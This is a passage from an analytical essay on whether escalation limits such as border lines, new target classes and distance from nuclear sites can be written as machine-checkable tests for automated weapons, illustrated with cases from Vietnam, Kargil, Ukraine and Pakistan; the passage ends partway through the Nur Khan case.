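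Governments have other reasons to avoid precision. Pakistan's ambiguity made it easier to adjust its policy as India's forces and doctrine changed, according to the Arms Control Association. A clear line also puts pressure on the government that drew it. In *When Redlines Fail*, Altman and Powers (2022) warn that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they don't think governments should give red lines up. Leaders who avoid clear red lines face less pressure to escalate after an attack, according to a Foreign Affairs essay (2026) on the American war with Iran. NATO has also left its position on cyber attack open.

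In April 2021, Putin openly left Russia's red line undefined. Common Dreams' *Red Lines and War* quotes him as saying, "Where it will be drawn, we will decide ourselves in each specific case." This is a standard, and programmers cannot convert it into a rule because the information they would need does not exist until Putin decides.

### Incidents at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union were far more precise about how their ships should behave in the Incidents at Sea agreement, which they signed in 1972. By the late 1960s their navies had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 Soviet warships collided with an American destroyer in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing the bomber's whole crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes these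 events as the culmination of nearly a decade of dangerous incidents.

Its main commitments are tested in the table. Their wording comes from Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, and a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Commitment | What a program would need | Machine-checkable? |
|---|---|---|
| Not simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships | The bearing of its own weapons and the position of the other ship | Yes, once someone sets an angle |
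| Not launching objects toward the other side's ships or illuminating their bridges | A record of its own launchers and lights | Yes |
| Avoiding manoeuvres in heavy traffic where recognised traffic separation schemes apply | A chart | Yes, once someone defines a manoeuvre |
| "Remaining well clear to avoid risk of collision" | Distance, course and speed | Yes, once someone sets a distance |
| Not hindering "the evolution of the formations" of the other side | A judgement of where the other fleet means to go | No |
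| Surveillance without "embarrassing or endangering" the ships watched | A judgement of embarrassment | No |
| "Greatest caution and prudence" when aircraft approach | A judgement of prudence | No |

Four of the seven pass, some of them after a programmer adds a number, because they concern the physical behaviour of a force's own ships, which those ships can measure. A captain doesn't have to judge what a pointed gun means to the Soviet government, because the agreement already prohibits pointing it. The area of application is also checkable, because a U.S. Navy instruction applies the agreement to American units operating on and over waters beyond the territorial sea.

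The navies handled the vaguer commitments by exchanging information on incidents through naval attachés and meeting every year to review the agreement. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had an interest in saying so, and any decline may have had causes other than the agreement. But relations between the two countries were poor in the early 1980s, so general goodwill is unlikely to explain it.

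The agreement has no rules for submarines operating against other submarines, an omission the United States insisted on, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

### The Israel-Lebanon understanding of 1996

The *Israel-Lebanon Ceasefire Understanding* (1996) ended a round of fighting between Israel and Hezbollah. It bars armed groups in Lebanon from attacking Israel with Katyusha rockets or "any kind of weapon", and bars Israel and those cooperating with it from firing at civilians or civilian targets in Lebanon. Neither side may use populated areas, or industrial and electrical installations, as launching grounds.

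The ban on attacks into Israel is among the easiest military commitments for a machine to check. Checking it requires an aim point and a border, and there is no minimum size of attack to dispute. Checking the ban on launching from certain places requires a map of those places. "Civilian targets" is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a house with a fighter in it still counts as one. A final clause preserves every party's right of self-defence, which a party could invoke to justify much of what the other clauses forbid.

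The understanding also shows that an exact prohibition can in effect permit whatever it does not cover. At the time, Israel occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, and no clause forbade Hezbollah to attack Israeli soldiers there, or Israel to attack Hezbollah's fighters. The two sides went on fighting in the strip. This was arguably intended, since neither would have accepted a complete ban.

Israel and Lebanon did not have to agree on every borderline case in advance, because the understanding set up a monitoring group with the United States, France and Syria. A party had 24 hours to submit a complaint. The group held around fifty sessions over about two years, and each ended with an agreed report. Software has to classify a strike before it happens, so it cannot rely on diplomats to settle borderline cases afterward.

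The complaints procedure helps explain why governments were willing to be exact in 1972 and 1996. When a Soviet ship pointed a gun or a shell hit a Lebanese village, the other side could complain instead of going to war, so it could accept a clear line that people would sometimes cross. A government that makes a nuclear threat has no such intermediate step, so being precise is more dangerous for it.

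A later agreement, the ten-day ceasefire of April 2026, is less exact in places. L'Orient Today's *Full text of the cease-fire agreement between Lebanon and Israel* (2026) reproduces its terms, which commit the Lebanese government to take measures to prevent Hezbollah attacks and guarantee Israel's right to defend itself. Software can detect a rocket crossing a border more easily than it can determine whether a government has taken adequate measures.

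### Russian warnings over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the fullest recent test of declared thresholds, because Russia issued many warnings and Ukraine and its supporters took several of the actions it had warned against.

| Russian warning | What happened next | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021: Putin says that offensive missile batteries in Ukraine would trigger action | NATO deployed none | Russia invaded in February 2022 |
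| September 2022: Putin threatens to use all available means to defend Russian territory, then declares Kherson and three other Ukrainian regions part of Russia | Ukraine advanced on the city of Kherson | Russian troops withdrew from the city in November |
| September 2022: the foreign ministry says that supplying longer-range missiles would make the United States a party to the war | Ukraine fired its first ATACMS in October 2023 | Russia continued the conventional war and did not attack the United States |
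| 2024: Russia warns that allowing long-range strikes on its soil would change the nature of the conflict | Ukraine hit the Bryansk region with American missiles in November | Russia issued its new doctrine and fired an Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the city of Dnipro without a nuclear warhead |

Nobody crossed the 2021 line on missile batteries, but Russia escalated anyway, which is a problem for any limit built from declared lines. In January 2026 Russia fired another Oreshnik missile, this time at western Ukraine, and called it a response to a drone attack on one of Putin's residences. Ukraine denied the attack. If the denial is true, no test of Ukraine's own actions could have predicted the strike.

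One reading of the record is that the red lines were bluffs. Nigel Gould-Davies, a former British diplomat, calls red lines "red herrings". He argues that they are almost never fixed features of a state's policy, because what a government says, or even believes, it won't accept can change radically and quickly. Kherson fits this argument well, since Russia declared the city its own territory, backed the claim with an implied nuclear threat, and gave the city up within weeks.

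The other reading is that Russia held back because its adversaries approached the lines slowly. The United States sent shorter-range rockets in 2022, allowed Ukraine to use longer-range missiles in occupied territory in 2023, and permitted strikes with them inside Russia only in late 2024. Each step had months to become normal before the next. If the United States had taken all these steps in the first week of the war, Russia might have reacted much more harshly.

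Both readings fit what happened, so the record can't show which is right. Telling them apart would take Russian documents, or a sudden crossing of a major line to compare with the gradual ones. The bluff reading also needs qualifying, because a state can escalate a long way without using nuclear weapons, and firing a new class of missile at a city was surely meant as a significant step. *Time for a Re-Think* (Rotnem, 2026) describes tensions between the United States and Russia as having "spiraled upward" since the invasion.

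Which reading is right matters for a software limit. If the warnings were bluff, a limit that copied them would have held up many useful strikes for no benefit. If moving slowly kept the peace between Russia and NATO, a program that referred the first strike of each new kind to a human would have been useful for the delay it caused, even though the human eventually approved the strike.

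## Testing for a border crossing or a new class of target

The first two clauses of the example policy cover strikes that land across a border or hit a new class of target. A programmer can't write a test for either clause until someone has made several choices that the wording leaves open, even though these two look like the easy ones.

### What the border test computes

On a digital map, a country is a polygon, a list of coordinates joined by straight edges. To decide whether a point lies inside it, a program draws a line outward from the point in any direction and counts the edges the line crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. Two programs given the same point and polygon will agree, except perhaps when the point is exactly on an edge.

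A strike involves more than one point, though. Suppose a country fighting an invader on its own soil launches a drone from home. The drone crosses a corner of a neighbour's airspace and hits a dam that the invader holds inside the defender's border, and the flood runs into the neighbour's fields. A test of the launcher or the impact returns "no crossing", while a test of the flight path or the effects returns "crossing". Clause 1 uses the word "lands", so it covers only the impact. Adding the flight path is easy, because the program can compare each leg of the planned route with each edge of the polygon. Adding the effects requires a model of how water, smoke or a power cut will spread, and two reasonable models may disagree.

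Even a test of the planned route can miss a real crossing. On 21 August 1967, American A-6 bombers attacked a railway yard about five miles from Hanoi and roughly 100 miles from China. Two of them then flew into Chinese airspace, where Chinese fighters shot them down. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Grumman A-6A Intruder 152625, Monday 21 August 1967* puts the deepest penetration at about eleven miles and quotes Peking Radio as saying the aircraft had "flagrantly intruded". Vietnam Air Losses, a record of American aircraft lost in the war, suggests that low cloud and thunderstorms may have forced the crews north and that they apparently missed their turning points. According to a press report from the time, reprinted in Rolling Thunder Remembered's *22 August 1967 Reprise on RT Ops on 21 August*, they were more likely making a desperate attempt to reach the sea with enemy fighters behind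 them. On either account, the aim point and the planned route were outside China.

### Whose map the program loads

Someone also has to choose the polygon. In each of the three places below, one strike gets opposite answers.

| Strike | "No crossing" | "Crossing" |
|---|---|---|
| A Ukrainian drone from Odesa hits the naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea | Ukraine's map, on which Crimea is Ukrainian | Russia's map, on which Crimea has been Russian since 2014 |
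| An Indian missile hits Muzaffarabad, in Pakistani-held Kashmir | India's official map, on which all of Kashmir is Indian | A map that treats the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, as the border |
| A Chinese missile lands in the Taiwan Strait, east of the median line but outside Taiwan's territorial waters | Any map of international borders | A map that includes the median line |

Loading the adversary's map seems to suit a test meant to predict the adversary's reaction, but it also lets the adversary tighten the limit by announcing a claim. When Russia declared four more Ukrainian regions its own in 2022, a Ukrainian force using the Russian map would have had to refer most of its strikes on the eastern and southern fronts to a human. Loading only one's own map makes the test too permissive. An Indian force would then treat a strike on Muzaffarabad, which Pakistan controls and India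 claims, as domestic. A cautious force could load both maps and hold any strike that crosses a border on either map. This rule is machine-checkable, though it would hold more strikes than necessary.

Two maps would still not be enough in the Taiwan Strait, because the median line isn't a border on either side's map. Both sides' forces mostly respected this unofficial line for decades, but Beijing now denies that it exists. A force that wants to test for crossings of the line has to name it in the policy. The Line of Control is better documented, because India and Pakistan marked it on agreed maps in 1972. But the agreed line stops short of the Siachen glacier, where their troops also face each other.

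Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that states might agree fairly easily on a geofence (a limit on where a weapon may operate), because the weapon only has to determine its own location rather than recognise a first strike. That is probably right for a settled border, but states that dispute a border would first have to agree on where the fence runs.

### Position error and jamming

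The program has only an estimate of any object's true position. Suppose a weapon's error at right angles to a straight border follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the aim point is a distance d on the near side. The chance that the weapon lands on the far side is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 10 metres and d is 20 metres, the chance is about 2.3%. To reduce it to one in a thousand, d has to be at least 3.1σ, or 31 metres.

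The test therefore needs another number, the highest chance of a crossing that the force will accept. It also needs a current value of σ, which jamming can change. A drone that loses its satellite signal may have to estimate its position from its own movements, and the error grows as it flies. If σ reaches 1 km, the same one-in-a-thousand standard requires a margin of 3.1 km. Two drones running the same code with the same target can then get opposite answers because one has been jammed for longer.

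Spoofing, in which the enemy transmits false satellite signals, is worse. The software may still use a σ of 10 metres when the drone is several kilometres from its calculated position, so a margin based on σ gives no protection.

Planners dealt with this problem long before satellite navigation. In August 1967, the month the two A-6s strayed into China, American aircraft raided targets near the Chinese border. Time's account, *The War*, reports that Pentagon officials saw little risk of accidental intrusion because communications, navigation and radar had improved. Pilots also had orders to make their bombing runs parallel to the border, presumably so that a bomb that overshot would not land in China.

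### The restricted zones over North Vietnam

Those raids were part of Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968. The White House set exact geographical limits on the campaign. According to *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982), pilots needed specific White House approval to strike anything within 30 miles of Hanoi, the capital, or 10 miles of Haiphong, the main port. Approval was less likely within 10 miles of Hanoi or 4 miles of Haiphong. A buffer zone along the Chinese border was 30 miles deep from Laos to longitude 106° east, and 25 miles deep from there to the Gulf of Tonkin. DocsTeach's *Rolling Thunder 53 Strike Map*, from January 1967, shows the prohibited areas as "red zones", so planners could check by eye whether a target was inside one (a point-in-polygon check).

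The exceptions were less exact than the distances. Pilots could not attack anti-aircraft missile sites in the inner circles. In the outer ring, they could attack a site outside populated areas if it was preparing to fire, but a site in a populated area only if it was firing. Software can measure the distance to Hanoi, but deciding whether a missile crew is preparing to fire requires judgement.

The distances also changed. In August 1966 military chiefs began letting pilots attack trucks, barges and railway cars as close as five miles from Hanoi, down from a limit of 30, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Bombs Nearer to Hanoi*. The following May the administration reportedly put both cities off limits again, perhaps out to 10 miles. N.Z. Press Association's *Hanoi Bombing Believed Halted* reported that it was unclear whether the new directive was meant to reduce the air war. If journalists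 in Washington couldn't tell what a new radius meant, the North Vietnamese probably couldn't either. A year later the CIA's *Possible Alternatives to the Rolling Thunder Program* (1968) examined the effects of shrinking the circles to 3 and 1.5 nautical miles.

Accounts differ on what the circles were for. Parks, an American military lawyer who thought the restrictions badly mistaken, says they were mainly meant to minimise civilian casualties. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Sanctuaries and Bombing Halts* lists them among limits meant to keep Chinese or Soviet forces out of the war. They could have served both purposes, but each calls for a different test. A missile site in an empty field near Hanoi is a good target under a test for civilian risk, but possibly a very bad one under a test for Soviet involvement if Soviet advisers are working there. The purpose of the buffer zone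 is less disputed. Time reports that the United States imposed it to prevent incidents with China.

North Vietnam used the zones as shelter. It unloaded trains inside the buffer and kept the supplies in the open until trucks could take them south at night. It also put missiles inside the circles. The missiles had a range of 17 nautical miles, so a launcher that American pilots could not attack could hit aircraft well outside the 10-mile line. Time and Parks both relied heavily on people who wanted fewer restrictions, but the stockpiling is hard to dispute because the first raid into the buffer, in August 1967, caught 143 rail cars.

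A government's decision to cross its own line can be as hard to interpret as the line itself. President Johnson personally approved the August raids, which came within twelve miles of China. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, titles its section on that month's additions to the target list "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". John Stennis was chairing Senate hearings at which generals and admirals called for heavier bombing. A Chinese analyst who read the raids purely as a message from Johnson would have missed the role of Senate pressure.

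It is unclear whether the buffer kept China out of the war. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam but never entered the fighting on the scale it had in Korea, even after the raids near its border and the intrusion by the A-6s. It may never have intended to go further. The buffer was also only one of several precautions. Thompson (2000), in *To Hanoi and Back*, notes that fear of Chinese intervention kept American B-52 heavy bombers to a very limited role over North Vietnam for much of the war.

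### The Line of Control in 1999

In 1999 India limited its air strikes to its own side of the Line of Control, a line Pakistan already recognised. That spring, Pakistani troops had crossed the line and dug in on the heights above the Indian town of Kargil. The Indian army asked for attack helicopters on 8 May, and the government refused because using them might lead to escalation, according to the USI of India, a military research institution. *The 1962 India-China War and Kargil 1999* (Sukumaran, 2003) reports that the cabinet approved air strikes on 25 May "with the stipulation that the Line of Control (LoC) was not to be crossed".

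The order is close to machine-checkable. It named a line and applied to aircraft, so compliance could be tested against the flight path. It also avoided the problem with India's official map. A test for international borders would have returned "no crossing" for an Indian aircraft anywhere over Pakistani-held Kashmir, which is useless if the aim is to reassure Pakistan. The two governments could still disagree about a particular flight. When Pakistani forces brought down an Indian jet on 27 May, Pakistan said it had crossed the line, and India denied it.

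In The Weekend Leader's *Vajpayee was firm on not crossing LoC during Kargil*, A. Y. Tipnis, the air chief at the time, recalls that the air force would have done the job better with freedom of action. He asked Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee again for permission to cross the Line of Control, and Vajpayee flatly refused.

The fighting stayed in the Kargil area, and Pakistan did not widen the air war. India's restraint probably helped, but so may have the nuclear tests both countries had carried out the year before and US pressure on Pakistan to withdraw. The limit may have been less firm than Vajpayee's answer suggests. Scroll.in's *India had ordered Air Force to bomb Pakistani targets*, which relies on a report by the broadcaster NDTV, says that Indian pilots were close to attacking targets in Pakistan on 13 June, after talks between the foreign ministers had stalled.

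The Wire's *Kargil @ 25* argues that neither India nor Pakistan had defined the space for conventional war below the nuclear threshold, and that this space would vary from sector to sector. India could be fairly confident that a strike on its own side of the Line of Control was safe, but it could not predict from the map what a strike 5 km across the line would do.

Observing the Line of Control seems to have conveyed restraint better than observing the American circles did, probably because the line was more familiar. Both armies had lived with it for 27 years. The circles existed only in American orders, and the North Vietnamese had to infer them from press reports and from where the bombs fell. Precision doesn't explain the difference, because a 10-mile radius is at least as precise as a line through the Himalayas.

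### When a class of target is new

Clause 2 needs a set, H, of the target classes the force has already struck. For each proposed strike, the program looks up the target's class and returns "new" if that class is not in H. If the strike goes ahead, the program adds the class to H.

Whether a strike hits a new class of target depends on how narrow the classes are. Suppose a force has hit an army ammunition depot, an air-defence radar and an airfield with fighters. It now plans five more strikes, in the order shown.

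| Planned strike | One class: military site | Four classes: depot, radar, barracks, airfield | Classes by contents, such as "airfield with long-range bombers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval fuel depot | Not new | Not new | New |
| Infantry barracks | Not new | New | New |
| Airfield with transport aircraft | Not new | Not new | New |
| Airfield with long-range bombers | Not new | Not new | New |
| Second airfield with long-range bombers | Not new | Not new | Not new |
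| **Strikes held** | **0** | **1** | **4** |

With four classes, the software holds the attack on the barracks but lets the attack on the bombers through. Most adversaries would surely care more about the bombers, especially nuclear-capable ones.

Splitting classes can add holds but never remove them. If a force has never hit an airfield of any kind, it has never hit an airfield with bombers, so any target that is new on the coarse list is also new on the fine one. In the extreme case, every site is its own class, and the test only checks whether the force has hit that exact site before. But the number of holds can't exceed the number of classes if a human approves every held strike and the force carries it out before proposing another.

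Experts have good reasons for dividing targets more or less finely. Parks prints two lists side by side. The first, from the target plan of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, has six categories: power, war-related industry, transportation, military equipment and supplies, petroleum, and air defence. The second, drawn from the law of war, has five main headings: economic, military, political, geographic and personnel. Parks compares them to show that the Joint Chiefs' categories were lawful, and the lists are consistent for that purpose, but they conflict as definitions of H. If a force has bombed only bridges, its first strike on a power station hits a new class of target on the Joint Chiefs' list, but not under the main legal headings, where transportation and power are both economic.

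In practice the White House drew finer distinctions than those in either list. American aircraft bombed the airfields at Kep and Hoa Lac in the spring of 1967, but Phuc Yen, the main military jet base, stayed off limits until 24 October. By August they had also damaged railway yards along the line from Hanoi to China, but had not touched the yard at Lao Cai, on another part of the Chinese frontier. A program that recorded only "airfield" and "railway yard" would have classed Phuc Yen and the Lao Cai yard as familiar targets.

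Finer target classes require more recent data, because a target's class can change while its coordinates stay the same, as when bombers leave a runway overnight. American pilots had a similar problem with North Vietnam's missile sites. For a time they could attack a site only after photographs had established that it was occupied, a requirement Parks calls impractical because the missiles kept moving.

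### Who updates the set

The example policy does not specify who maintains H. If the program updates it automatically from a record of what the weapons hit, one mistake can widen the limit permanently. Suppose a drone strike on an ammunition depot hits the power station next door. The program adds "power station" to H, and from then on clause 2 never holds a strike on a power station. If the adversary accepted the first hit as an accident, it could regard the next one as the first deliberate attack on its electricity supply. A record of this kind would have listed London as an established target after the accidental bombing of August 1940.

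Recording the intended target instead of the actual one fixes that case, but it doesn't help if the target list is wrong. If the list describes an embassy as a warehouse, the program will treat it as another warehouse and allow the strike.

A more cautious method keeps the log and H separate. The log records every hit, and a person decides afterwards whether to open the class to further strikes. The policy then has to distinguish permission for one strike from permission for the whole class, as the White House did in Vietnam. It gave limited authority for repeat attacks in the outer rings around Hanoi and Haiphong but none in the inner circles, where a crew that missed a bridge needed new approval to try again.

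## Testing for closeness to nuclear forces

Clause 3 of the example policy depends only on a target's location. The software measures the distance from the aim point to every nuclear site on the list and holds the strike if the shortest distance is under 50 km. Two programs could differ by a couple of hundred metres if one treats the Earth as a perfect sphere and the other doesn't, so the policy should specify which model of the Earth to use. The calculation is otherwise trivial, and the difficulties come from the radius and the list.

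### What a 50 km circle costs

A circle with a radius of 50 km covers about 7,850 square km. Non-overlapping circles around thirty sites would put about 236,000 square km under the limit, nearly the area of the United Kingdom. That is about 1.4% of Russia but almost 30% of Pakistan. One circle around the military headquarters in Rawalpindi would also include Islamabad, the capital. Halving the radius would cut the area to a quarter.

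The right radius depends on what the circle is for. It could be much smaller than 50 km if the aim is to guard against stray bombs, but a wide circle makes more sense if the adversary might mistake an incoming missile for a nuclear attack. Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* quotes the adviser, Rana Sanaullah, as saying that Pakistan's military had "just 30 or 45 seconds" to judge whether an Indian missile carried a nuclear warhead. A BrahMos cruise missile covers roughly 1 km a second, so he was describing the last 30 to 45 km of its flight. A propeller drone at 180 km/h would take 15 minutes to fly 45 km. To reduce the risk of such a mistake, a limit in seconds of flight would be better than one in kilometres, and software can compute it just as easily.

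### What the list misses

A launcher that leaves its base at 40 km/h could be up to 240 km away after six hours, if the roads allow it. A circle of that radius covers about 181,000 square km, roughly 23 times the area of one of the fixed circles. A submarine on patrol has no fixed position to list. Any list will also omit secret sites, and even the known ones may be guesses. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) attaches "considerable uncertainty" to its estimate of the arsenal because neither Pakistan nor other countries publish much about it.

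"Nuclear site" is also ambiguous. In June 2026 a Russian drone damaged a building at a storage site for spent nuclear fuel near Chernobyl, according to Ukrainian officials quoted in Outlook India's *Ukraine Says Retired Chernobyl Nuclear Power Attacked By Russian Drones*. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the strike threatened no nuclear force. The test would flag this strike if its list of sites came from a register of nuclear facilities, but not if it listed only weapons bases. There are good reasons to protect both kinds of site, but radiation is a different danger from nuclear war and may need a different radius.

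The worst omissions are probably the radars, satellites and transmitters that hold no weapons but that nuclear forces depend on.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is the sharing of bases, sensors, weapons or communications between nuclear and conventional forces. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1992) argued that conventional operations on land, at sea or in the air could naturally create pressure for nuclear escalation, even if nobody made a mistake or wanted a nuclear war. The pressure arises when a commander attacks a target for ordinary military reasons and the attack also weakens the adversary's nuclear forces.

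Such shared assets are common. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement*, note that some American and Russian ports host submarines with and without nuclear weapons, and that China's DF-26 missile can reportedly carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The United States uses the same satellites and radars to warn of a nuclear attack and to trigger defences against conventional missiles.

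Suppose Russia attacks the American satellites that would detect its conventional missile launches, so that the missiles can get past defences in Europe. Washington would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack on the United States. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, James Acton, a physicist who studies nuclear policy, says of such an attack that "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war". His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) calls this effect "misinterpreted warning".

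Acton identifies a second mechanism that works even if Washington does not expect a nuclear attack. The United States plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they launch, which requires very good sensors and communications. If it starts to lose those sensors and communications, it may act early for fear that it will soon be too late, an effect he calls the "damage-limitation window". In a later preface, he says that damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail, but political leaders might not know that.

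An older mechanism, crisis instability, applies mainly to Russia and China. Either might fear that American conventional strikes are disarming it, and respond by dispersing its missiles. The United States could then mistake the dispersal for preparation to launch.

In *Beijing's Nuclear Option*, an essay in Majalla, the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how this could happen in a war over Taiwan. She writes that China's attack submarines and nuclear-armed submarines share a shore-based communications system. An American strike on the transmitters to hamper the attack submarines would also cut Beijing off from the nuclear-armed ones. Conventional and nuclear missile units often belong to the same base headquarters, and some missiles come in both versions, which are barely distinguishable in aerial surveillance.

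Experts disagree about how likely escalation would be. Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, answered Talmadge in a letter, *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), that the threshold for nuclear use is very high and the chances of it very small. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, an article in the journal International Security, puts the risk in a major conventional war at "extremely low". Talmadge doesn't consider the risk high in absolute terms either, so she and Blair disagree less than their exchange suggests. In her reply in the same exchange, she describes Blair as virtually certain that China would understand a careful choice of targets. A software limit can be worthwhile even if escalation is unlikely, because a hold only delays the strike.

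### Testing for function

A transmitter 1,000 km from the nearest submarine may be essential to it, while a barracks 5 km from a warhead store may have nothing to do with the warheads. A functional test would therefore ignore distance and check whether the target does a job for nuclear forces. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, provides a starting point, and Leveringhaus (2017), in *Article Review 85*, lists her four categories of nuclear-relevant target:

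1. nuclear weapons or their components;
2. the platforms that deliver them;
3. conventional forces that support them; and
4. information assets, such as command networks and surveillance.

The first two mostly require recognising equipment. The third is very large, because attack submarines protect nuclear-armed submarines and coastal air defences cover missile bases. A force fighting China would therefore have to refer much of its campaign to a human.

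A narrower test would take backups into account. Suppose a country has three transmitters that can reach its submarines, and any one of them is enough. A strict test holds the strike on the first transmitter, while a lenient test holds only the strike on the last. The lenient test needs a diagram of which facilities serve which nuclear functions and a reliable record of which facilities still work. If one of the three transmitters is already broken and the record doesn't show it, the software will allow a strike on the last working one.

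Both tests are machine-checkable once someone supplies the diagram, but the adversary keeps most of the necessary facts secret. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, found too little public information to assess how the number of backups in the Russian and Chinese systems had changed since the Cold War.

The facts also go out of date, sometimes because the attacker buys new weapons. According to Acton, Russian and Chinese missile-warning radars mostly can't detect existing American conventional weapons, so attacking the radars would do little to help those weapons get through. If the United States acquired longer-range conventional missiles, American commanders would have a new reason to attack the radars in a conventional war.

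A change in the law can have a similar effect. According to The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026), Pakistan created the post of Chief of Defence Forces in November 2025, and its holder heads the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear weapons. The army chief holds the new post, so a strike on his headquarters is now functionally closer to the nuclear forces, although the headquarters' location hasn't changed.

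Leveringhaus's more basic criticism is that Talmadge considers the adversary's perceptions even more important than the technical threat but offers no useful categories for them. A program based on her four categories would therefore leave out the factor she considers more important.

### Three cases

The table gives the answers that each test would have returned if the attacker had used it.

| Strike | Distance test | Target-class test | Functional test |
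|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine on the Armavir radar, May 2024 | Hold, if the list includes warning radars | Hold if the class is "early-warning radar", allow if it is "radar" | Hold |
| Ukraine on the Orsk radar, May 2024 | Hold, if the list includes warning radars | Allow | Hold |
| Ukraine on bomber bases, June 2025 | Hold | Allow | Hold |
| India on Nur Khan air base, May 2025 | Hold, if the list includes the nuclear headquarters | Depends on the order of strikes | Probably allow |

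#### Early-warning radars, May 2024

In May, Ukrainian drones attacked the radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, and damaged at least one of its two radars. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) dates the attack to 22 May, while RFE/RL dates it to 23 May. On 26 May, another drone attacked a similar radar at Orsk, near Kazakhstan (Kyiv Independent, *Ukrainian drone strikes Russian early-warning radar, traveling record-breaking 1,800 kilometers*). Satellite images showed signs of fire there but no visible damage to the radar. Both stations are used to detect ballistic missiles heading for Russia.

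Ukrainian officials said the radars monitored their forces, drones and missiles. According to Acton's calculations, which Liang reports, Armavir could help detect Ukrainian ballistic missiles only over a narrow sector that includes Crimea, because of the Earth's curvature and the height of the radar's antennas. Orsk faces the Middle East and western China, so it probably had no meaningful role in monitoring Ukraine. A class test with fine categories would have held the first strike for human approval. Once a human had approved it, the test would have allowed the second strike, on Orsk, even though Ukraine had much less military reason for that one.

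Readers could also disagree about which class Armavir belongs to. RFE/RL said the site provides air-defence coverage and cited a defence website for its missile-warning role. That website, The War Zone, reported in *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* that the attack appeared to be the first of its kind on a site linked to Russia's strategic defence.

American officials feared that Russia might see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear warning system, and raised the concern with Ukraine. On 3 June the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, threatened an "asymmetrical response" and accused Washington of failing to prevent the attacks. No nuclear response followed. Acton had called the Armavir strike "a bad idea" in Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia's War on Ukraine*, but said that it probably wouldn't lead to further escalation.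 The outcome doesn't show that a hold would have been a mistake, since two strikes are little evidence about a danger that everyone expects to be rare.

More recent strikes show that a test based on what a radar does could include too many radars. On 16 October 2026 Ukraine hit a Nebo-U radar in Krasnodar Krai, the same region as Armavir. The Ukrainian General Staff, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *General Staff* (2026), said this type detects aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. A program that searched equipment descriptions for "ballistic missiles" would group it with the Armavir radars, although it is an air-defence radar. In November Ukrainian drones hit three more radars that covered the port of Ust-Luga, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Struck Three Radar Stations That Provided Air Defense* (2026). A test for range might separate the two kinds fairly well, because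 the Armavir radars reach some 6,000 km and air-defence radars reach hundreds of kilometres.

#### Bomber bases, 1 June 2025

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and launched them from trucks beside air bases that house long-range bombers. One of the bases, Belaya, is 4,300 km from Ukraine, according to PISM's *Ukraine Attacks Strategic Bomber Bases in Russia*. A border test that checked only the drones' flight paths would have returned "no crossing". The target-class test would have allowed the operation because Ukraine had been attacking bomber bases since December 2022.

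The functional test returns "hold" because the same aircraft and crews carry out both conventional and nuclear missions. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* explains that the two missions differ only in the missile loaded on the Russian bomber. But the loss was small in nuclear terms, since even 20 destroyed bombers would be about 3% of Russia's roughly 700 missiles and bombers for strategic nuclear weapons. According to the article, Russia probably did not see its ability to retaliate as under threat. The article judges that destroying a docked nuclear-armed submarine would be much more escalatory, but a yes-or-no test gives the same answer for both attacks.

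A test that counted the remaining bombers would be better in principle, but the attacker would need an accurate count. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft, independent analysts at Jane's confirmed 22 as heavily damaged or destroyed, and the Ukrainian General Staff confirmed at least 12 destroyed bombers.

Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Meduza in *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that Ukraine seemed to have struck only bombers of the types used to attack it. It apparently spared the Tu-160, which Russia reportedly had not used in this way. Missile Matters lists the Tu-160 among the targets, so it is uncertain whether Ukraine held back. A rule limiting strikes to types that have taken part in attacks would be quite easy to code, since it needs only the type of aircraft and a record of which types have attacked. It would also give the adversary a plausible conventional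 explanation for each strike.

A few days later, Russia attacked Kyiv and other cities with missiles and drones and called the attacks retaliation. It had carried out similar attacks for years, so it is hard to say how much of these were a response.

#### Nur Khan, 10 May 2025

Nur Khan is a transport and refuelling base in Rawalpindi, a few kilometres from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. India hit it with missiles on the last day of a short war that followed a terrorist attack in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan's foreign minister later confirmed damage and injuries there, according to The Hitavada's *Pak's Foreign Minister confirms India's strikes on Nur Khan Air Base* (2025).

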